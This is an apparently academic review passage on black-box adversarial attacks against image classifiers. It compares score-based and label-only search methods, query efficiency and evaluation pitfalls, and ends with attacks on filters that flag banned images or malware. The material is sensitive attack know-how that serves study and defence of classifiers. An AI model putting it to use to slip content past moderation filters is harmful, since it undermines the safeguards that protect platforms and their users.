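ZOO, the coordinate-wise attack by Chen and colleagues, updates 128 values of the image at a time with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each value separately. Ilyas and colleagues claim that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than ZOO, but they did not compare the two directly, because ZOO minimises $L_2$ distance and works to a fixed budget. Alzantot and colleagues' later measurements on ImageNet imply a ratio of about 177, although ZOO succeeded on few of those images.

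A saving of that size more likely comes from how the methods use gradient information than from NES having better information. The accuracy of a gradient estimate can be measured by the cosine of its angle to the true gradient, which is 1 when the two agree and 0 when they are at right angles. With $n$ random directions in a space of $d$ values, the cosine is about $\sqrt{n/d}$. For 50 directions and 268,203 values, it is 0.014, which corresponds to an angle of 89.2 degrees, and if the gradient's values are roughly normally distributed, only about 50.4% of the signs are correct. A batch of $n$ randomly chosen coordinates typically has the same cosine, so the two methods provide about equally little information per query. However, NES moves every pixel at every step and stops at the first success, while ZOO moves 128 values at a time and also uses queries to reduce the distance. Nudging all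 pixels at once also changes the score far more than nudging one, so rounding errors do less damage.

An estimate this poor can still guide an attack because the errors of successive steps point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, while the small correct parts add up. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how accurate a single step needs to be. They gave a random 20% of the gradient's coordinates the correct sign and chose the other signs at random, so about 60% were correct overall. One step of size 0.05 then fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 images.

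### What the attacker already knows about the gradient

*Prior Convictions* also argues that NES is close to the best possible method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance, because its estimate nearly coincides with the least-squares estimate, which has the smallest error in that situation. For 100 queries and 300,000 values, the proof's bound on the gap between the two estimates is too loose to be useful. The bound is 5/4 of the gradient's squared length, and the gap can never exceed the squared length itself. The conclusion probably still holds, because 100 random directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular to one another, and the two formulas agree for perpendicular directions.

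An attacker can partly predict the gradient, because successive gradients during an attack are similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 at the step size NES used. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, so averaging the gradient over small square tiles keeps much of its direction. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry built both facts into an attack based on bandit optimisation, a framework for making repeated choices while seeing only the results of the options chosen.

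Their attack keeps a running guess $v$ at the gradient. In each round it draws a random $u$ and forms two variants, $v + \delta u$ and $v - \delta u$. It takes a trial step in the image along each variant, queries the model on both results, and shifts $v$ towards the variant that raised the loss more. It then moves the image along $v$. Because $v$ carries over what earlier rounds found, the estimate needs only two queries per round, whereas the NES attack in the same $L_\infty$ experiment used 100 samples per step. Because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, the attack stores $v$ as one number per colour for each tile of 6 × 6 pixels, about 7,500 numbers in all.

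The results below are for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 under an $L_\infty$ limit, with at most 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Failures | Mean queries, own successes | Mean queries, images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit, carrying $v$ over | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandit, carrying $v$ over, with tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

On the images that NES could solve, the plain bandit attack used 30% fewer queries than NES. Its figure in the middle column is slightly worse only because it also solves harder images. Under an $L_2$ limit, most of the improvement came from the tiles: failures fell from 34.4% to 30.4% when the attack carried $v$ over, and to 15.5% with tiles as well. On the network VGG16, however, the full bandit attack failed on 17.2% of images under an $L_2$ limit, and NES on 11.6%. This may be because Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry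 kept the settings they had tuned for Inception-v3.

### CMA-ES and the shape of the cloud

NES and the bandit attack scatter their samples equally in all directions. CMA-ES also adapts the shape of its sampling distribution. It draws candidates $x_i = \bar{x} + \sigma y_i$, where $\bar{x}$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the step size, and $y_i$ is a normally distributed vector with covariance matrix $C$. The diagonal entries of $C$ set how widely each component of $y_i$ varies, and the off-diagonal entries set how strongly each pair of components varies together. $C$ starts as the identity matrix, so the first samples spread equally in all directions.

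The algorithm queries the model with every candidate, ranks the candidates by score, and moves $\bar{x}$ to a weighted average of the best few. Because it uses only the ranking, rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the search. In NES, by contrast, a large difference in margin affects the update more than a small one.

It then updates the covariance. In the outline by Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, the rule is

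$$C \leftarrow (1-c)\,C + \frac{c}{b}\,p\,p^{T} + c\left(1-\frac{1}{b}\right)\sum_{i} w_i\, y_i y_i^{T},$$

where the sum runs over the best candidates with weights $w_i$, $c$ sets how fast the matrix forgets, and $b$ divides the weight between the two new terms. Suppose, leaving $p$ aside, that $C$ starts as the identity for two pixel values, $c$ is 0.2, and the one good candidate raised both values by one unit, $y = (1, 1)$. Then

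$$C = 0.8\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + 0.2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0.2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two values now have a correlation of 0.2, so a candidate that brightens one is more likely to brighten the other. The search doesn't need a crossover operator to keep the pair intact.

The vector $p$ is the evolution path, a sum of the mean's recent moves in which older moves count less. Opposite moves cancel and repeated moves accumulate, so $p p^T$ stretches the sampling distribution along directions where the search keeps advancing. The matrix $y y^T$ alone cannot distinguish steady progress from swinging back and forth, because it is the same for $y$ and $-y$. A similar sum controls the step size $\sigma$, which grows if recent moves add up to more than random ones would and shrinks if they cancel.

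### Too many pairs of values

A covariance matrix for $d$ values has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has $d = 150{,}528$, so its matrix has 11,329,414,656 entries, which take 45 gigabytes to store at four bytes each. The algorithm also needs the square root of the matrix to draw candidates, and Meunier and colleagues call the method "catastrophically slow" in high dimension for this reason. Even with enough memory, an attack with 10,000 queries would have about one score for every million entries, far too few to estimate them.

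The usual solution is a diagonal covariance matrix, which keeps one variance per value and sets the covariance between every pair of values to zero. Storage and computation then grow in proportion to the number of values. The search can still learn that some values need larger changes than others, but not which values should change together. In the example above, the diagonal version would keep the two ones and drop the 0.2, which returns the matrix to its starting state, so the search would learn nothing from the successful candidate.

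Meunier and colleagues compared the two versions on a grid coarse enough to make the full matrix practical. They divided the image into tiles and gave all pixels in a tile the same change. If their figure of 50 tiles is per side, with one value per colour, there are 7,500 values and about 28 million distinct matrix entries. The table shows success rates and median queries on Inception-v3 at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05. The untargeted test used 10,000 images with at most 10,000 queries each, and the targeted test used 1,000 images with at most 100,000 queries each.

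| Attack, 50 tiles | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 95.1%, 249 | 92.5%, 18,053 |
| CMA-ES, diagonal | 98.7%, 191 | 94.0%, 3,797 |
| CMA-ES, full | 99.2%, 259 | 100%, 4,692 |
| CMA-ES, diagonal, corners only | 97.4%, 38 | 64.2%, 4,619 |

The diagonal version has lower medians than the full one, so on a typical image, learning the pairs takes more queries than it saves. The full matrix helps on hard cases. In the targeted test it solved all 1,000 images, while the diagonal version left about 60 unsolved. This fits the idea that some targets need coordinated changes in different parts of the image, though the experiment does not isolate that cause.

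Those runs minimised the probability of the true class or, in targeted attacks, maximised that of the target class. Meunier and colleagues repeated the untargeted test with the margin as the fitness and called the results comparable, but the full version's mean query count fell from 630 to 491.

In the "corners only" version, every tile changes by the full limit, up or down, and the distribution is a probability of "up" for each tile. This assumes that good perturbations sit at the corners of the allowed region. Untargeted attacks succeed quickly, and with 30 tiles instead of 50 the median was 20 queries. If CMA-ES ran with its usual default of roughly 30 candidates per generation, the attack succeeded on half the images before the search first updated its distribution. For targeted attacks the corners are too restrictive, and the success rate fell to 64.2%.

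### Searching a smaller space

Tiles help partly because they improve each estimate of the gradient. Suppose the tiles are $k$ pixels on a side, and let $q$ be the cosine between the true gradient and its tile-averaged version. The search now covers $k^2$ times fewer values, so with the same number of random directions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient rises from about $\sqrt{n/d}$ to $qk\sqrt{n/d}$. If neighbouring pixels had unrelated gradients, $q$ would be about $1/k$ and tiling would gain nothing. Any similarity between neighbours raises $q$ and improves the estimate. With tiles of 6 × 6 pixels, the cosine could be up to six times larger.

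Convolutional networks are also vulnerable to random tiled noise. Meunier and colleagues changed each tile at random by plus or minus the perturbation limit, without any search, and a single such image often fooled the classifier at a limit of 0.05. The best number of tiles was the same for all three networks they tried. They acknowledge that this vulnerability partly explains their low query counts, since an evolution strategy's first samples are close to random noise. The weakness may be limited to undefended networks of that period. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial examples, a purely combinatorial search did slightly better than their best evolution strategy.

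A coarse grid can also exclude every solution. Chen and colleagues start with noise on a 32 × 32 grid, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, and switch to a 64 × 64 grid when progress stalls. In one example, a targeted attack on a bagel photograph failed on the coarse grid, but the failed noise still showed which regions the classifier was sensitive to, and the finer search sampled those regions more often. Smooth enlargement assumes that effective changes vary gradually across the image.

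*Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2018) made a stronger assumption, that position hardly matters. It ran NES with momentum on one small region and repeated the result across the image. The targeted attack always succeeded on Inception-v3, with a mean of 1,701 queries. But it started from a plain grey image and had no limit on the change, so we can infer little from this result about attacks on real photographs within a limit.

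Another option is to write the perturbation as a sum of waves and search only the strengths of the broad ones. Chen and colleagues mention the discrete cosine transform, a standard way of doing this, as an alternative to their grid. There is reason to doubt that broad patterns are enough, as both methods assume. The one-pixel stripes from which QuEry Attack starts often fool a network at once, and they are too fine for either broad waves or tiles of 6 × 6 pixels to produce. *Prior Convictions* reports a related test on 5,000 ImageNet images, in which the gradient was not concentrated in a few pixels, wavelets (short, localised waves) or principal components. No small set of these components holds most of the gradient's information, but searching one may still work, because an attack can do without most of the gradient.

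*AutoZOOM* (2018) replaces the fixed grid or waves with a learned encoding. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and rebuilds them, and estimates gradients in the space of codes. Effective perturbations then have to resemble patterns that the rebuilding half of the network can produce. Meunier and colleagues object that the attacker must first obtain a suitable collection of images and train the autoencoder on it, which may be unrealistic. The query count does not include this preparation.

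## How does the search work when the model returns only a label?

Every search described so far ranks candidates by the model's scores. If the model returns only a label, candidates with the same label tie, and any slope estimated from them is zero. Labels can guide the search only near the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer switches from one class to another.

Attackers therefore give up the margin and minimise the distance to the original image instead. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, use an objective equivalent to

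$$L(x') = \begin{cases} \|x' - x\|_2 & \text{if the model returns a wanted label} \\ \infty & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where a wanted label is any wrong one in an untargeted attack and the chosen class in a targeted attack. The attacker can calculate the distance without the model, so a query settles only one yes-or-no question. (The answer need not be a class. Occam, a label-only attack on speech recognisers, works from transcripts.)

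Near the original image, the objective is infinite in every direction, so a search cannot rank candidates. Most decision-based attacks therefore start from an image that already has a wanted label and work back towards the original. An untargeted attack can start from random noise, and a targeted one from a photograph of the target class. Because the starting image already has a suitable label, the attack uses its queries to shrink the change, and papers report the distance reached after a given number of queries.

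Other methods also turn labels into a number that varies smoothly. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes one that searches over directions and scores each by the distance to the boundary along it, which requires a binary search for each score. A label-only version of NES queries many noisy copies of a candidate and uses the share that receive the wanted label in place of the missing probability.

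### Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack by Brendel and colleagues is a random walk along the decision boundary. Each step moves in a random direction, adjusted to keep the image the same distance from the original, and then slightly towards the original. If the model still returns a wanted label, the walk continues from the new image. Otherwise it stays at the old one. The attack tunes the size of the sideways move so that about half of these moves keep a wanted label, as would happen if the boundary were flat. It has converged when the step towards the original shrinks to zero.

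On the ImageNet network ResNet-50, the walk reached a median squared distance from the original image of $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ per pixel value, less than half the $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. But the walk took 1.2 million queries on average, while the white-box attack took 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. Ten runs on one image ended at essentially two different perturbations of similar size.

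The walk learns little from rejected candidates. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses them to estimate a gradient. Each round begins with a binary search between the current image and the original, which finds a point $x_t$ almost on the boundary. The attack then queries $B$ small random steps from that point and computes

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\,u_b,$$

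where $\phi$ is +1 for a wanted label and −1 for any other. (The full version subtracts the average of $\phi$ to reduce noise.) It moves along $g$, halving the step until the result has a wanted label, and starts the next round.

For the invented two-value image from the last section, the margin has slope (2, −1). From a point where the margin is zero, a step along (0.89, 0.45) raises the margin and gets weight −1, while a step along (−0.32, 0.95) lowers it and gets weight +1. The weighted sum of the two directions is (−1.21, 0.50), which is within about 4 degrees of (−2, 1), the direction in which the margin falls fastest.

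That was a lucky draw, but label-only estimates are also surprisingly accurate in high dimension. If the boundary is nearly flat and the search point is exactly on it, $n$ queries in a space of $d$ values give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about $0.8\sqrt{n/d}$. NES with scores gets about $0.71\sqrt{n/d}$ from the same number of queries, because it uses them in opposite pairs. But the label-only attacker has to keep returning to the boundary, and each return takes about 26 queries for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. HopSkipJump starts with 100 random steps per round and uses more in later rounds.

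The table gives median $L_2$ distances for 100 ImageNet images on ResNet-50.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright say that untargeted HopSkipJump matches white-box attacks on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. The white-box attacks in that comparison were targeted, which makes them harder. Targeted HopSkipJump did not match them within 25,000 queries.

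An attack may not benefit from returning to the boundary. *Triangle Attack* (2021) introduced a geometric method that does not return to it, and also tested the method with a binary search added to every round. The success rate generally fell as more queries went into the binary search.

### One parent and one child

Dong, Su and colleagues built their attack on a form of CMA-ES with a single parent and a single child. Each face image has 37,632 values (112 × 112 × 3).

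1. The algorithm draws random noise on a coarse grid of 45 × 45 × 3, or 6,075 values, with a separate variance for each value and no covariances.
2. It keeps a twentieth of these values, favouring those with high variance, and sets the rest to zero.
3. It enlarges the noise smoothly to the size of the image and adds a pull towards the original, $\mu(x - x')$.
4. It queries the model with the result. If the child has a wanted label and is closer to the original, it replaces the parent, and the algorithm raises the variance along directions that keep succeeding.

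The pull is necessary because a random step in high dimension is almost at right angles to the line back to the original, so it increases the distance. The attack sets the standard deviation of the noise to 1% of the current distance. If the noise were spread over all 37,632 values with equal variances, it would be 1.94 times as long as that distance, and adding it at a right angle would more than double the distance. The paper proves an upper bound on the chance that a step without the pull improves the result, and in this case the bound is about 1 in 35,000. The real chance is far smaller, because the proof relies on an inequality that is very loose for normally distributed noise.

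The algorithm adjusts the strength of the pull, $\mu$, using an old rule for evolution strategies with a target success rate of one in five. After each round, it multiplies $\mu$ by $e^{P - 0.2}$, where $P$ is the recent share of successes. The pull grows by 22% when $P$ is 40% and shrinks by 18% when $P$ is zero.

The main tests used 500 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same person, and the attack had to make a network treat them as two people. Against the network SphereFace, the attack's mean squared error after 5,000 queries was $8.9 \times 10^{-5}$, compared with $2.9 \times 10^{-3}$ for the best rival, the method that searches over directions. The attack's result was 33 times smaller as a squared error, but less than 6 times smaller as a distance. By 100,000 queries, the Boundary Attack's error had fallen to $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$, close to this attack's $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$.

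The paper's component tests show which components produced the gain. The table gives mean squared errors on SphereFace after 10,000 queries. Each row except the Boundary Attack adds one component to the row above.

| Version | Error × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 7.0 |
| One parent, one child, equal fixed variances | 2.6 |
| With learned variances | 2.4 |
| With selection of values | 1.7 |
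| With the coarse grid | 0.34 |

Learning the variances, which makes this method a version of CMA-ES, reduced the error by only 8%. The learned variances also help choose which values to change. Using a coarse grid reduced the error fivefold, but a 15 × 15 × 3 grid was too coarse and left relatively large perturbations.

### EvolBA

*EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) adds a population to HopSkipJump's rounds. The attack samples 117 candidates from a CMA-ES distribution with a diagonal covariance and a mean on the boundary, and queries them all. It moves the mean towards candidates with a wanted label and away from the rest, shortening the step until the new point has a wanted label. It then returns to the boundary by binary search. The attack uses no coarse grid, so it searches all 150,528 values.

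The attack can also use fine detail from a fractal image. An optional starting method replaces the original image's finest detail with the fractal's, then does the same with coarser detail until the label changes. After 1,000 queries, an optional jump applies the same replacement to the current mean to get the search out of a local optimum.

The table gives mean $L_2$ distances over 50 ImageNet images after 10,000 and 30,000 queries. ViT is a vision transformer, and the other three are convolutional networks.

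| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolBA | 6.51, 3.09 | 6.78, 3.52 | 3.70, 1.85 | 6.71, 3.08 |
| EvolBA with jump | 6.54, 3.07 | 6.72, 3.51 | 3.76, 1.86 | 6.62, 2.95 |
| HopSkipJump | 5.70, 3.28 | 5.82, 3.07 | 41.15, 31.48 | 6.23, 3.37 |
| Boundary Attack | 9.57, 3.86 | 11.05, 4.28 | 8.62, 2.05 | 9.90, 3.65 |

HopSkipJump is ahead of EvolBA at 10,000 queries on three of the four networks. By 30,000, EvolBA is 6% better on VGG19, 9% better on ViT and 15% worse on ResNet-50. With only 50 images, these differences could easily be due to chance. EvolBA's large lead on Inception-v3 is hard to interpret because HopSkipJump barely works on that network, where even the Boundary Attack beats it by a factor of 15. Tajima and Ono attribute such failures to local optima, but a fault in the set-up could produce the same result.

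The jump changes the final distance by at most 4%. The fractal start helps early on, cutting the distance on Inception-v3 from 21.54 to 12.15 at 2,000 queries. But with the same fractal, both versions reach 1.85 at 30,000 queries.

Tajima and Ono chose their population size by testing six values on ten images. The mean distance was 2.26 for a population of 39, 2.19 for 78, 1.96 for 117, 2.17 for 156, 2.02 for 195 and 2.09 for 234. The default of 39 did worst, but there is no clear trend above it, and ten images are too few to show that 117 is best. With one binary search per round, 30,000 queries allow about 460 rounds for a population of 39 and about 210 for 117, so running fewer than half as many rounds did little harm.

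### DACES and selective querying

A full population is expensive because each candidate takes a query. DACES, from 2026, avoids many of those queries. Duwe, Münz and Hoos, in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, use CMA-ES with a diagonal covariance and a population of 23, and rank candidates by distance with a large penalty for the original label. If every candidate has a wanted label, distance alone gives the ranking and the model has nothing to add. DACES therefore increases its queries in three stages:

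- While the population is far from the boundary, it queries only the candidate closest to the original. If that one has a wanted label, the algorithm assumes that the others do too.
- Once the closest candidate has returned the original label, the algorithm queries the six closest in each generation.
- When at least 75% of those six return the original label, it queries all 23. It can later go back to six, but not to one.

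Querying every candidate would allow about 1,300 generations in 30,000 queries. The selective version runs about 2,350, or 80% more, at an average of roughly 13 queries per generation. The drawback is that the algorithm never penalises a candidate it hasn't queried. If four of the six closest candidates fail, unqueried ones take their places and influence the next distribution, whatever label the model would give them.

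Unlike most decision-based attacks, DACES starts by keeping the mean at the original image and widening the distribution by a constant factor each generation until candidates begin to cross the boundary. The first successes are then fairly close to the original, so the search doesn't have to work back from pure noise. The paper says that one success ends this phase, but its printed threshold would require two. The phase continues while at least 95% of candidates have the original label, and after one success 22 of 23 (95.7%) still do.

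Duwe and colleagues ran five attacks on 200 images per network with 30,000 queries each. They scored each attack by the area under its curve of distance against queries, so a lower score is better and reducing the distance early helps. CGBA is a geometric attack that searches along a semicircle between the original image and a point on the boundary.

| Attack | ImageNet, mean of 7 networks | ImageNet, ViT only | CIFAR-100, mean of 4 networks |
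|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 146,325 | 214,425 | 40,819 |
| HopSkipJump | 186,050 | 218,035 | 36,100 |
| One parent, one child | 255,207 | 379,982 | 90,818 |
| Triangle Attack | 257,215 | 380,992 | 85,331 |
| CGBA | 303,547 | 103,177 | 32,021 |

DACES has only the third-best average on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, according to the paper's own figures, although the paper claims the best average on both data sets. On ImageNet, its lead over HopSkipJump falls from 21% to 11% without the one adversarially trained network. DACES searches a coarse grid on ImageNet but all 3,072 values on CIFAR-100, which may explain part of the difference in results between the data sets. On the three convolutional networks for CIFAR-100, the attack with one parent and one child did as well as DACES or slightly better.

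DACES has a clearer advantage in running time. It took 25 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 75 for CGBA and 300 for the attack with one child, which can test only one image at a time. DACES also finds small perturbations on images where the other attacks do badly. When the best result for each image is chosen from all five attacks, the mean $L_2$ distance is 1.44, but it rises to 2.26 without DACES.

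### Patches

A patch attack may change a region of the image by any amount, and the aim is to keep that region small. In *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) describe DevoPatch, which reduces the problem to choosing four integers, the coordinates of two opposite corners of a rectangle. It fills the rectangle with the pixels from the same position in a photograph of another class. The fitness is the number of changed pixels if the model returns the wanted label, and infinite otherwise. The algorithm draws its starting rectangles at random, with an average area of about 42% of the image, keeps those that produce the wanted label, and then shrinks them through evolution.

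The search uses differential evolution on whole numbers. Each new candidate is the best rectangle plus the difference between two others, with −1, 0 or 1 then added at random to each coordinate. The candidate replaces the worst member of the population if it is better than that member. Scaling the difference by the usual 0.5 would fail because late in the search the coordinates often differ by only 1, and half of that can round to zero.

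On 1,000 ImageNet images and the network ResNet-152, the average patch covered 10.0% of the image in untargeted attacks and 23.8% in targeted ones. The search reached its smallest patch after about 1,350 and 1,260 queries, respectively. Success was 100% in both cases, which is close to guaranteed because every starting rectangle must already produce the wanted label. Patch area is therefore the more meaningful result. In the targeted attacks, nearly a quarter of the picture shows something from the target class, so it is debatable whether the model's answer is wrong.

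In untargeted attacks, the search stops improving long before it reaches its limit of 10,000 queries, which suggests premature convergence. In a separate test, raising the population from 10 to 30 shrank the patch for untargeted attacks from 12.2% to 8.1% of the image but increased the number of queries from 1,327 to 4,164.

### How much more does a label cost than a score?

None of these evolutionary studies tests a score-based attack with real scores on the same images. Chen, Li and colleagues come closest, running score-based patch attacks on artificial scores derived from labels, at equal query budgets. Patch-RS, a random search, succeeded on 55.4% of untargeted attacks and 0.1% of targeted ones with patches about as large as DevoPatch's. These results show how badly a score-based search does without real scores, but not how many queries real scores would have saved.

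NES can run the same algorithm on labels as on scores. The label-only version that Dong, Su and colleagues tested uses about 25 queries to replace each score and needs 40 of these values per step, for a total of 1,000 queries. It did worse than every other attack in their comparison. The factor of 25 applies only to attacks that rebuild the score, and HopSkipJump and the evolutionary methods don't do this.

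Attacks that use scores and attacks that use only labels can be roughly compared on ImageNet under an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05. With scores, the diagonal CMA-ES of Meunier and colleagues needed a median of 191 queries for an untargeted attack on Inception-v3. With only labels, untargeted HopSkipJump on ResNet-50 had a median distance of 0.057 after 1,000 queries, just outside the limit, so it needed at least five times as many queries. In targeted attacks, CMA-ES needed a median of 3,797 queries, while HopSkipJump still had a median distance of 0.091 after 20,000. Some of this gap is not due to labels, because the networks and images differ and CMA-ES benefited from a coarse grid.

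## What does a query cost, and how should queries be counted?

Comparisons like these count every query equally, which is convenient because a query count doesn't depend on the experimenter's hardware. But an attacker spends money and time and risks discovery, and these don't rise together. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, gives fees, rate limits and the wish to avoid suspicion as reasons for limiting queries. It also describes a case where the attacker can query almost freely because the model is on their own hardware, inside a secure enclave that hides its parameters.

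### Money, time and rate limits

Query fees affect evaluators as much as attackers. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per thousand queries, a single attack with a budget of 10,000 queries costs at most ten dollars, but a test on 1,000 images could cost 10,000 dollars. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) note in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the few label-only attacks researchers had tried on commercial systems used only three to five images because of the expense.

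The time an attack takes depends on how many queries can run at once. Suppose a population of 50 runs for 100 generations and each query takes 0.1 seconds. The 5,000 queries take 500 seconds if they run one at a time, but 10 seconds if the model handles 50 at once. The fee and the defender's log are the same either way. More hardware can't shorten the 10 seconds, because the search has to rank one generation before it can produce the next.

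A single-candidate search must wait for each answer before sending the next query. If it needs 2,000 queries, it uses fewer than the population-based search but takes 200 seconds, twenty times as long. Under a rate limit of 60 queries a minute, parallel evaluation no longer helps, so the population-based search takes 83 minutes and the single-candidate search takes 33.

A query count leaves out the time the attacker spends on its own computation. Bayesian optimisation, for example, fits a statistical model to all the earlier answers before choosing each new query, so it slows down as answers accumulate. Suya and colleagues compared a Bayesian attack with RayS, a simple random search that flips the signs of blocks of the perturbation, when both could see only labels. The Bayesian attack succeeded on more images at low query counts, but RayS succeeded on considerably more in the same running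 time. When the attacks could see scores, Square Attack beat the Bayesian method on both measures. CMA-ES with a full covariance matrix also uses extra local computation to save queries, so its running time should be reported with its query count.

### Averages that leave out failures

Most papers report a success rate and the mean or median number of queries among successful attacks. Here are two hypothetical attacks on the same 100 images, each with a budget of 10,000 queries per image.

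| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which it succeeds | 60 | 95 |
| Mean queries, successes only | 500 | 1,200 |
| Mean queries, failures counted at 10,000 | 4,300 | 1,640 |
| Total queries divided by successes | 7,167 | 1,726 |

The usual mean leaves out failed attacks, which makes A look more than twice as efficient as B. But A also used 400,000 queries on the 40 images where it failed. With failures included, the mean is (60 × 500 + 40 × 10,000)/100 = 4,300 queries per image for A and (95 × 1,200 + 5 × 10,000)/100 = 1,640 for B.

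B could even be faster than A on every image. If B took 400 queries on each of the 60 images that A solved, and an average of 2,571 on the other 35, its mean over successes would still be 1,200. B's mean is higher only because it solves harder images, as in the bandit attack's comparison with NES. A median over successes has the same flaw. A median over all images, with each failure counted as taking more queries than any success, avoids it as long as more than half of the attacks succeed.

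Counting failures at the full budget is fairer, but the result depends on the budget. If the limit were 100,000 and neither attack solved another image, A's mean would rise to 40,300 and B's to 6,140. It is better to plot the share of images solved against the number of queries allowed. Let $T_i$ be the number of queries the attack needs on image $i$, infinite if it never succeeds, and let $S(q)$ be the share of the $N$ images it solves within $q$ queries. For a budget $B$,

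$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(T_i, B) = \sum_{q=0}^{B-1}\bigl(1 - S(q)\bigr).$$

The left side is the mean query count with failures counted at the full budget, and the right side is the area above the success curve. The curve therefore gives this mean for every budget up to the largest one tested. It also shows whether the ranking of two attacks changes with the budget, for example if one is ahead at 300 queries and the other at 3,000, which no single average can show. One long run per image is enough to draw the curve, unless the attack adjusts its settings to the budget and so needs a separate run for each one. Label-only attacks start from an image that already has the wanted label, so success has to mean getting within a stated distance of the original image.

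### What the comparative studies found

Even success rates are often not comparable between papers. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) reviewed 20 attacks and separated three conditions that a success might have to meet: the wrong label, a query limit and a distance limit. None of the seven score-based attacks it lists includes a fixed query limit in its definition of success. Their success rates still depend on a query budget, because every run has to stop at some point.

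Their main example compares Square Attack's 92.2% success rate on Inception-v3 with 100% for ZO-ADMM, an attack that estimates gradients. (Their table gives 98% for ZO-ADMM.) Square Attack had to stay within an $L_2$ distance of 5, while ZO-ADMM's rate counts any misclassified result, however large the change. The number of queries can also differ widely between models, even for the same attack and limit. At an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05, Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries on ResNet-50 and 197 on Inception-v3.

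Suya and colleagues found that differences in what the attacker knows can also distort a comparison. ODS-RGF had beaten Square Attack with the help of four surrogate models, the substitutes used in transfer attacks, while Square Attack had none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models in the simplest way, by first trying adversarial examples made on the surrogates and then running Square Attack only where those failed.

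| Attack | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, with surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack, with surrogates | 100% | 117 |

The apparent advantage of ODS-RGF reversed, and the competing attack now needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. Most of the saving must come from images that needed almost no search on the target model. A fair evaluation of any evolutionary attack that starts from a surrogate's perturbation also needs a baseline with the same starting point.

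The largest comparison is *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which ran 29 query-based attacks in a common code base. Its query averages count only successful attacks, the flaw described above, but it also plots success rate against query budget. On ResNet-50, the success rates of four score-based attacks that use surrogates rose fastest and reached the highest levels. Square Attack was the best of the random searches. The query counts exclude the work of obtaining a surrogate, which may be the hardest part if the target's training data are private.

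These results are of little use for judging most population methods, because the 16 score-based attacks include NES but no genetic algorithm, particle swarm or CMA-ES. The benchmark covers attacks published from 2017 to 2023, so it also predates EvolBA and DACES. Even at a generous perturbation limit of 32/255, NES succeeded on only 79% of images, while every other score-based method reached 100%.

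Zheng and colleagues rank the target models by difficulty using the mean number of queries divided by the success rate. This corrects only slightly for failures. In the invented example, A would score 833 and B 1,263, so A would still look like the better attack. Similarly, a model that resists 40% of attacks could look weaker than one that resists 5%. Their conclusion that newer networks such as vision transformers are harder to attack may well be right, but the ratio is weak evidence for it.

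They also found that some images take many queries whichever attack is used, probably because they lie far from the decision boundary. Although individual images vary widely, five random sets of 1,000 images gave nearly the same averages. Many of the evolutionary studies use 50 to 200 images. With 50 images and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 images. Running rival attacks on the same images removes part of this noise, because the same images tend to be hard for all of them.

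### When some queries cost more than others

A fee per query is the same whatever the answer. A filter for malware or banned images is different, because an input that it flags may lead to a suspended account, while one that passes costs almost nothing. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{total}\,c_0 + Q_{flagged}\,c_{flagged},$$

where $c_0$ is the basic price of any query and $c_{flagged}$ is the extra price of a flagged one. They measured both counts for label-only attacks on ResNet-50, treating the image's original class as the one the filter bans. Between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. RayS, for instance, made 328 queries in the median case, of which 244 were flagged.

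The share of flagged queries should be higher still for score-based attacks. An untargeted score-based search starts at the original image and stops at its first success, so every earlier candidate still has the original label. If that label is the banned one, all the queries except the last are flagged. When testing a filter, a method that needs fewer queries in total can therefore still make more flagged ones.

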